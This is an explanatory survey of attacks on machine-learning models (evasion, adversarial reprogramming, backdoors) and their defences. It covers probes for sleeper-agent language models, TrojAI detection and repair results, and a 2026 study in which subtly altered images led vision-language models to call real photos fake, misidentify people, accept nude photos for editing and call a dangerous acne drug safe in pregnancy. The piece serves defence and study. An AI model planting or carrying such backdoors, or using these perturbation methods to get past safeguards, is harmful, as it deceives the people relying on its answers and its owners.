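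The result may depend on how the team made the sleeper agents. They trained the models to switch sharply between two kinds of behaviour, which might have created an unusually clear internal signal. MacDiarmid and colleagues acknowledged that a model that became deceptive by itself might lack such a signal. The probe also has to run while the model is in use, because a scan before deployment would miss the backdoor unless its inputs happened to include the trigger.

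More ambitious attempts to find a backdoor in a model's activations have had less success. TrojAI's testers trained sparse autoencoders on a model whose backdoor was triggered by the word "playfully". Sparse autoencoders describe a model's activity as a combination of features from a large dictionary. The testers could not identify a feature for the backdoor because inputs without the trigger produced similar differences.

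### Checking inputs as they arrive

An owner can also leave the model alone and look for inputs that contain a trigger. STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the fact that a strong trigger overrides everything else in a picture. The owner blends each incoming photo with N different clean photos and looks at how uncertain the model's answers are:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k p_{n,k}\log_2 p_{n,k}$$

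Here $p_{n,k}$ is the probability the model gives label k for the nth blend, and H is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty. When a photo of a banana is blended with a dog, a bus or a chair, the model should spread its probability over several labels. If it divides the probability evenly among four labels, the entropy is 2 bits. If the photo has the yellow square, the model may still give "toaster" a probability of 99% for every blend. If the remaining 1% goes to a single other label, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits. The owner rejects photos whose entropy is unusually low.

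STRIP needs clean photos and output probabilities, but not the weights, so a customer of someone else's service could use it. It has to run the model many times for each input. It also relies on the trigger still working after the input is blended with another picture. A trigger that works only on stop signs might go undetected, because blending also makes the sign harder to recognize.

One TrojAI team trained a network to do this kind of check. Its inputs were the victim model's activations for the incoming image and for 300 clean reference images. One version rejected suspicious images, while another corrected the activations so that the model would give the right label. The testers measured success by fidelity:

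$$\frac{a_{\text{before}}-a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{c_{\text{after}}}{c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here a is the attack success rate and c is the clean accuracy. A perfect defence scores 1. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first fraction is set to 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score. The table gives results from a round with 24 hidden image classifiers.

| Defence | Attack success rate (%) | Clean accuracy, backdoored models (%) | Clean accuracy, clean models (%) | Fidelity |
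|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24 | 71 | 51 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting images | 20 | 84 | 91 | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7 | 96 | 98 | 0.94 |

The last result is excellent, but the team had trained its network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, with examples of their triggers. Few owners have comparable training data. The pruning score is also worse than it looks, because if half the hidden models were clean, leaving every model unchanged would have scored about 0.5.

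### Repairing the model

Pruning removes parts of a network that seem to serve only the backdoor. The owner runs clean inputs through the model and deletes the neurons that rarely activate. This can work because some neurons respond only to the trigger, as in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network. But a neuron can also serve both the backdoor and the model's normal task, so pruning may damage the model or leave part of the backdoor behind. Fine-pruning therefore adds further training on clean data after the deletions.

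If the owner has recovered a trigger, they can train the model to ignore it. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes how the owner stamps the recovered trigger on clean images and trains the model on them with their correct labels, where the attacker used wrong ones. Training text classifiers this way with triggers recovered by DBS reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. The recovered trigger doesn't have to match the original exactly, but it has to be close enough that the model also learns to ignore the original.

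Selective amnesia, another method from TrojAI, does not require the owner to know the trigger. The owner first trains the model on clean images with random labels, so that it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor. They then train it on a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. The model relearns its original task but not the backdoor, because these images contain no examples of it.

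Repair has worked much less well on large language models. In TrojAI's round for these models, the testers used MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, instead of clean accuracy. The best entry reached a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers in the repaired models still worked 66% of the time on average. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 hidden models were clean, so leaving every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. The organisers' example program scored 0.45.

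Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. A repair can lower the attack success rate for triggers the testers know, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate. A low rate also doesn't mean the backdoor is gone, since the one that pirate-style training suppressed later came back. Repair usually reduces accuracy somewhat too, with no benefit if the model was already clean.

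### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a model's owner can sometimes remove even the undetectable backdoors from the 2022 work. Their method avoids running the model directly on the attacker's input.

The simplest example is a task whose correct answers follow a linear rule f, so that for any r

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

Suppose the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that adding a random r to x gives a completely random input. The owner has a model that is right on 99% of inputs, but the attacker has chosen an x on which it is wrong. The owner picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Because the attacker doesn't choose r, each of these inputs is random and has a 1% chance of giving a wrong output, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the owner repeats this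 three times and takes the most common result, the chance of an error falls to about 0.1%.

This works however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor, and the owner needs only black-box access. But it depends on the task: Goldwasser and colleagues proved versions for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for some other functions with a simple mathematical structure. Nobody knows a similar rule for photos, where the right label for a photo of a banana can't be worked out from the labels of random images.

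REFINE, published by Yukun Chen and colleagues in 2025, is a practical defence for image classifiers that uses model reprogramming and also doesn't require finding the trigger. The owner keeps the suspect model's weights fixed, puts a trainable network in front of it, and shuffles the meanings of its labels, so that "ostrich" might mean "banana". They then train the front network on clean images until the relabelled answers match the ones the model originally gave.

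To make the model label a banana "ostrich", the front network has to change the picture drastically, which is likely to destroy a trigger along with the picture's other original features. A milder change, such as a slight blur, might leave the trigger intact, while a stronger blur would make the original labels unreliable. Shuffling the labels avoids this trade-off because the transformed image no longer has to look like a banana to the model. However, the owner needs enough clean images to train the front network and has to run it on every input. Training also requires white-box access to the model, which a customer of a photo-labelling service would not have.

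## What each attack assumes and what it achieves

Evasion, adversarial reprogramming and backdoor attacks all end with someone sending a model an input and getting an output that the model's owner did not intend. They differ in what the attacker has to do first and what the attacker gains.

| | Evasion | Adversarial reprogramming | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After deployment | After deployment | Before deployment, and again to use the trigger |
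| Access needed | Queries, or a similar public model | The weights or many queries; for a chatbot, often just instructions | The training data, training process, model file or memory; later, the input |
| Do the weights change? | No | No | Usually |
| Does one pattern serve many inputs? | Sometimes | Usually | Yes |
| Must the pattern be small? | Usually, so that the right answer stays the same | No | No, but it should be rare in ordinary inputs |
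| Measure of success | Share of altered inputs that get a wrong or chosen answer | Accuracy on the new task | Attack success rate and clean accuracy |
| Who is harmed | People who rely on the answer | The operator, and anyone the new task harms | The owner, and people who rely on the answer |
| Who could notice | Someone who compares the input with the answer | The operator, from unusual queries | The owner, by scanning the model or its inputs |

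Only the backdoor attacker has to act twice, first to plant the backdoor and then to trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. That is true when an attacker poisons training photos to make a yellow square the trigger, but an attacker who plants the backdoor by flipping bits in memory never touches the training data.

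The attacks also differ in how much computation each input requires. An attacker with 1,000 photos to alter normally needs 1,000 separate evasion calculations. Reprogramming takes one long search, after which the attacker puts the same frame around every digit. A backdoor requires no calculation once it is in place, so someone with no technical skill can trigger it with a Post-it note.

Most evasion research limits the size of the change because the problem is otherwise trivial. The attacker could replace the banana with a photo of a toaster, and "toaster" would then be correct. Elsayed and colleagues point out that reprogramming needs no such limit. A framed digit has no correct photo label to preserve, so the attacker can use every pixel the digit does not need. A trigger can also be large, such as a colour filter over the whole photo, but customers will keep setting off a common one by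 accident.

A customer who uploads a photo of a banana and gets the label "toaster" back can see the mistake, unless the label goes straight to another program. Nobody outside the company would notice a stranger using the service to read digits, because the other customers still get correct labels. A backdoor is hardest to notice before its first use, when the company's ordinary tests show nothing wrong.

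### What evasion achieves in 2026

Evasion research long had few practical consequences, since little depends on whether a classifier confuses a panda with a gibbon. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) argues that this changed when people began asking vision-language models whether a photo is genuine or a medicine is safe. An attacker can alter an image so that the model mistakes it for something else and gives a confident answer based on that mistake. The image looks unchanged to the user, who may trust the answer.

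The team tested six models: Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used none of these models' weights. Instead, they computed the changes on several public CLIP models, which turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. For an original image $x_s$ and a target z, they searched for

$$\arg\max_x \sum_{f\in E}\mathrm{Sim}\big(f(x),f(z)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|x-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

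E is the set of CLIP models, and Sim is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. The search used ordinary projected gradient descent with 15,000 steps. Usually, no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attacker's goal | Altered images | Models tested | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a real historical photo called fake | 8 | 6 | 37.5–100 |
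| Have a public figure identified as a chosen other person | 90 | 4 | 22.2–54.4 |
| Prevent recognition of a public figure | 90 | 4 | 84.4–95.6 |
| Have a nude photo accepted for redrawing as a cartoon | 100 | 3 | 70–100 |
| Get round a ban on editing photos of public figures | 100 | 1 | 86 |

The paper's headline range of 22% to 100% covers the tests on identity and nudity. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are missing from the identity tests because they refuse to name people in photos. Hiding someone's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one, just as untargeted evasion is easier than targeted evasion.

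The historical photos included the Moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled them fake least often and an image version of Gemini 3 did so most often, though eight photos are too few for a reliable ranking. The target in this test was the phrase "fake news", which almost answers whether a photo is real, so the altered image may have worked partly as a hidden suggestion. The tests that used another picture as the target are clearer evidence of evasion.

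Even the lowest rate could be enough for an attacker, who can test images privately and publish only one that works. If each new version independently had a 22% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten worked would be $1-0.78^{10}$, or about 92%. Real attempts on the same photo are probably not fully independent. A reprogrammed model that read only 22% of digits correctly would be almost useless, because its user needs most of the answers to be right.

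In one of the more alarming demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues altered a photo of an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects so that it resembled a prenatal supplement to the models. Five of the six models then called it safe in pregnancy every time. In another test, every model recommended a $50 watch over a $440 one after the team altered the cheaper watch's photo to resemble a Rolex.

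The attack has limits. The models read printed text well, so the medicine photos needed changes of up to 32 instead of 8. Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article fooled none of the models. Altering the whole screenshot fooled some models, but not when the question directed them to the text. Long answers can also expose the attack, as when Grok explained the dangers of the acne medicine to someone who had shown it a box of painkillers. The team chose the images by hand, and a careful viewer could see some of the changes at high resolution.

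These attacks worked on models whose weights the team had never seen, whereas the digit program made for ResNet-18 failed on other networks. Zhang and colleagues note a similar contrast in earlier research: images that cause misrecognition transfer between models much more reliably than images that make a model break its rules. They attribute this to different models sharing basic ways of representing what is in a picture. A program depends on how one network combines the frame with the digit, which is less likely to be the same in another network.

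### One pattern, several attacks

A universal perturbation, the toaster patch, an adversarial program and a trigger are all single patterns that an attacker adds to many inputs. What the attacker searches for separates them. Let v be the pattern, $x_i$ an input with correct answer $y_i$, t a target label, and h the label map, which gives the victim's label for each answer. Leaving out size limits and masks, the searches are roughly:

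| Attack | Search |
|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | $\max_v \sum_i L(\theta, x_i+v, y_i)$ |
| Toaster patch | $\min_v \sum_i L(\theta, x_i+v, t)$ |
| Adversarial program | $\min_v \sum_i L(\theta, x_i+v, h(y_i))$ |
| Backdoor | $\min_\theta \sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i)+\sum_i L(\theta, x_i+v, t)$ |

Zheng and colleagues treat an adversarial program as a kind of universal perturbation, and their straight-line approximation covers both. If g is the average gradient and the pattern's size in the p-norm is at most ε, the best pattern lowers the loss by

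$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The patch and the program use the same formula. Every photo used to find the patch pushes the pattern towards "toaster", but a program's gradients can cancel because different pictures need different labels.

Adding the same pattern to every photo can raise a linear model's "toaster" score on all of them, but it cannot reprogram the model. Elsayed and colleagues therefore note that a linear approximation can explain ordinary evasion but not reprogramming.

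The attacks also differ in how much information their outputs carry. A patch that works perfectly makes the service give the same wrong answer, "toaster", for every photo, so the answer reveals nothing about what the photo shows. A digit program that works perfectly produces the right answer for each of the ten digits, which gives $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of information per picture.

A backdoor attacker searches over the weights θ, so they can choose any pattern v in advance. But someone who later finds a small square that makes the network label every photo "toaster" cannot tell from the square alone whether an attacker planted it. They could try the square on a network that someone else trained separately. A planted square should have no effect there, whereas the universal perturbation made for VGG-19 also changed more than half the labels on five other networks. The result is only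 a clue, because some universal patterns fail on other networks, and two networks may have learned from the same poisoned data.

Some attacks belong in both categories. In the one-bit attack on a small network, the computed trigger worked about half the time before the attacker flipped the bit, and changing the weights made it more reliable.

### Natural trojans

Reese and colleagues studied natural trojans, which are harmful shortcuts that networks learn from untampered data. In their image experiments, they preferred the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent.

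In nine of the first twelve rounds of the TrojAI competition, 4% to 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half the teams' best detectors. In the other three rounds, the share was 1% to 3%. These false alarms don't prove that the models have a weakness, since detectors also make mistakes for other reasons.

The testers then searched for weaknesses in traffic-sign classifiers. For both clean and backdoored models, they computed patches of three sizes and placed them on the sign or in the background. The smallest patches on the signs covered 5% to 15% of the sign, much like the coloured polygons used as planted triggers.

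The search on a backdoored model sometimes found the planted backdoor. Among small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on signs that a planted trigger also affected, 73% produced the same wrong label as the trigger. After the testers excluded patches that overlapped with planted triggers, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, compared with almost 100% for planted triggers.

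These were ordinary adversarial patches, so the experiment measured how closely evasion can imitate a backdoor. The patches were less reliable than planted triggers, which supports treating planted triggers as a separate kind of attack. But a sticker that works even half the time could still be dangerous on a road.

The third study came closer to the idea of a learned shortcut. Suppose a network has seen soccer fields beside schools but rarely on military bases. A base with a soccer field might then pass for a school, and an enemy who knew this could build one on purpose. To look for such weaknesses, the testers compared a network's error rates on images of the same class with and without some feature:

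$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}}$$

Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p* is the error rate for the two groups combined. If the feature makes no difference, S should usually lie between −2 and 2.

They applied this to a vision transformer that sorted satellite images into about 60 kinds of place with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, comparing images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with those from other hours gave an S of −14.3. The testers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a value this large. The method assumes that features such as hour and location vary independently, which may not be true of real satellite images. An attacker also can't add an hour of the day to a scene the way they could add a sticker, so the result shows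 a systematic weakness rather than a ready-made trigger.

For language models, Reese and colleagues define natural trojans but do not measure any. They compared a clean version of Gemma-2 with two others, one trained to become condescending at the word "thick" and one at "seriously". In five test prompts for each word, the model trained on that word attended to it more than the other two did. This comparison describes how a planted trigger works but does not test whether clean models have triggers of their own. The accidental triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found, such as fishing trips, are closer to natural trojans, but the models that had them were trained on deliberately harmful examples.

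### Why one defence does not stop all three

Adversarial training shows why a defence against evasion can leave a backdoor in place. If an attacker has added stamped photos $x'_j$ with the target label $y_t$, adversarial training minimises

$$\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)+\sum_j \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x'_j+\delta,y_t)$$

The first sum trains the network to classify a slightly altered banana as a banana, and the second trains it to classify a slightly altered banana with a yellow square as a "toaster", because training treats the poisoned labels as correct. This could make the backdoor more reliable. The first sum offers little protection against the square, which changes pixel values by far more than ε.

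TrojAI's testers used adversarial training of varying strength on the traffic-sign classifiers, and the planted triggers still worked almost every time. The testers kept only models with reliable triggers, so this shows that a backdoor can survive adversarial training but does not show how often that happens.

Adversarial training may also make backdoor scans less reliable. Reese and colleagues compared the settings of the wrongly flagged clean models with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In the fourth round, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which tended to be highest in the flagged models. It stood out again in the fifth round, which used text models, but so did the training data. Half of the 36 flagged models had been trained on the same one of eleven datasets. The link with adversarial training did not appear in every round, and a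 test of many settings will sometimes find a link by chance. Still, an owner who uses adversarial training to protect a model against evasion should check whether a backdoor scanner works on models trained that way.

Adversarial training did not stop reprogramming either, since the protected Inception V3 still classified 97.5% of framed digits correctly. Defensive distillation trains a second model to reproduce the first one's probabilities, with the aim of making it harder to fool. In *AI Product Security*, a guide for developers from the telecoms company Ericsson, Isaac and Reno (2023) warn that this method does not protect against poisoning and may only increase the computing needed for reprogramming.

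Other defences fail to carry over from one attack to another because they check for something the other attack does not involve. Comparing a downloaded model file with the publisher's original can reveal a backdoor that someone added later, but evasion and reprogramming work on the genuine file. A detector that looks for thousands of similar queries may catch a search for an adversarial program, but it would miss the altered medicine photo, which an attacker can compute on their own machine and upload once.

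Safety training does not help in that case either, because the model's answer matches its perception of the image. Zhang and colleagues suggest having models explain their reasoning so that users can spot a mismatch with the picture. They also mention cryptographic checks that tie an image to the camera that took it. These checks would expose a digitally altered photo, but an unaltered photo of a stop sign with a physical Post-it note on it would pass.

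### How official and industry lists class the attacks

Companies often use published lists of attacks to decide what to test for, and these lists differ in how they cover reprogramming. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) give it its own entry in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a joint list from Microsoft and Harvard University. For each of their 11 kinds of deliberate attack, they note which security property it violates (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and whether the attacker breaks the technical rules of access. Isaac and Reno list four AI-specific attacks. The 2025 vocabulary by Vassilev and colleagues has separate indexes for predictive AI, such as classifiers, and generative AI, such as chatbots.

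| List | Evasion | Reprogramming | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Violates integrity; breaks no access rules | Violates integrity and availability; breaks no access rules | Violates confidentiality and integrity; breaks access rules |
| Isaac and Reno | Own entry | Own entry | No separate entry, but poisoning has one |
| Vassilev and colleagues, predictive AI | Violates integrity | No entry | Violates integrity |
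| Vassilev and colleagues, generative AI | No entry | No entry | Violates integrity and privacy |

Siva Kumar and colleagues define integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. Backdoors clearly violate this, but evasion and reprogramming change only the input. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as making a system fail at its intended purpose and produce the predictions the attacker wants, which fits evasion better. Reprogramming still fits poorly, because a photo service that labels a framed digit an "ostrich" had no correct answer to give.

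The 2019 list also divides backdoors by who plants them. Its backdoor entry concerns a dishonest company that trains the model, which counts as breaking the rules of access. Its poisoning entry includes people who feed a system bad data through ordinary use, which does not break those rules. The same yellow square could therefore fall under either entry, depending on how it got into the model.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is organised by the steps an attacker takes, so it separates planting a backdoor from inserting the trigger later. This matches how a backdoor attack unfolds, but a reader has to combine several entries to see all of it.

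Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the 2025 vocabulary, probably knew about reprogramming, even though the vocabulary has no entry for it. Isaac and Reno adapted their list of attacks, which includes reprogramming, from an earlier list of his. The vocabulary is meant to cover the most widely studied and currently effective attacks, and reports of real reprogramming attacks are hard to find. The only attack listed under "misuse violations" in its generative index is prompt injection. The index may change, since the US standards institute announced in June 2025 that the index's first page contains an error.

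The generative index has no entry for evasion either, although the altered photos of 2026 fooled generative models. A company that used only this index as a checklist might test its assistant for prompt injection but never test whether an altered picture can fool it.

Microsoft's engineers are more likely to come across reprogramming. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) organised the company's guide to rating the severity of AI security flaws around the 2019 list, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* also follows that list.

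What an attack assumes also matters legally, because an attack that breaks no technical access rule may be hard to fit into existing law. Siva Kumar and colleagues put both evasion and reprogramming in this category, since the attacker sends queries just as a customer would. Even for tampered models, they leave open whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies and whether a developer who unknowingly used such a model would be liable for the damage.
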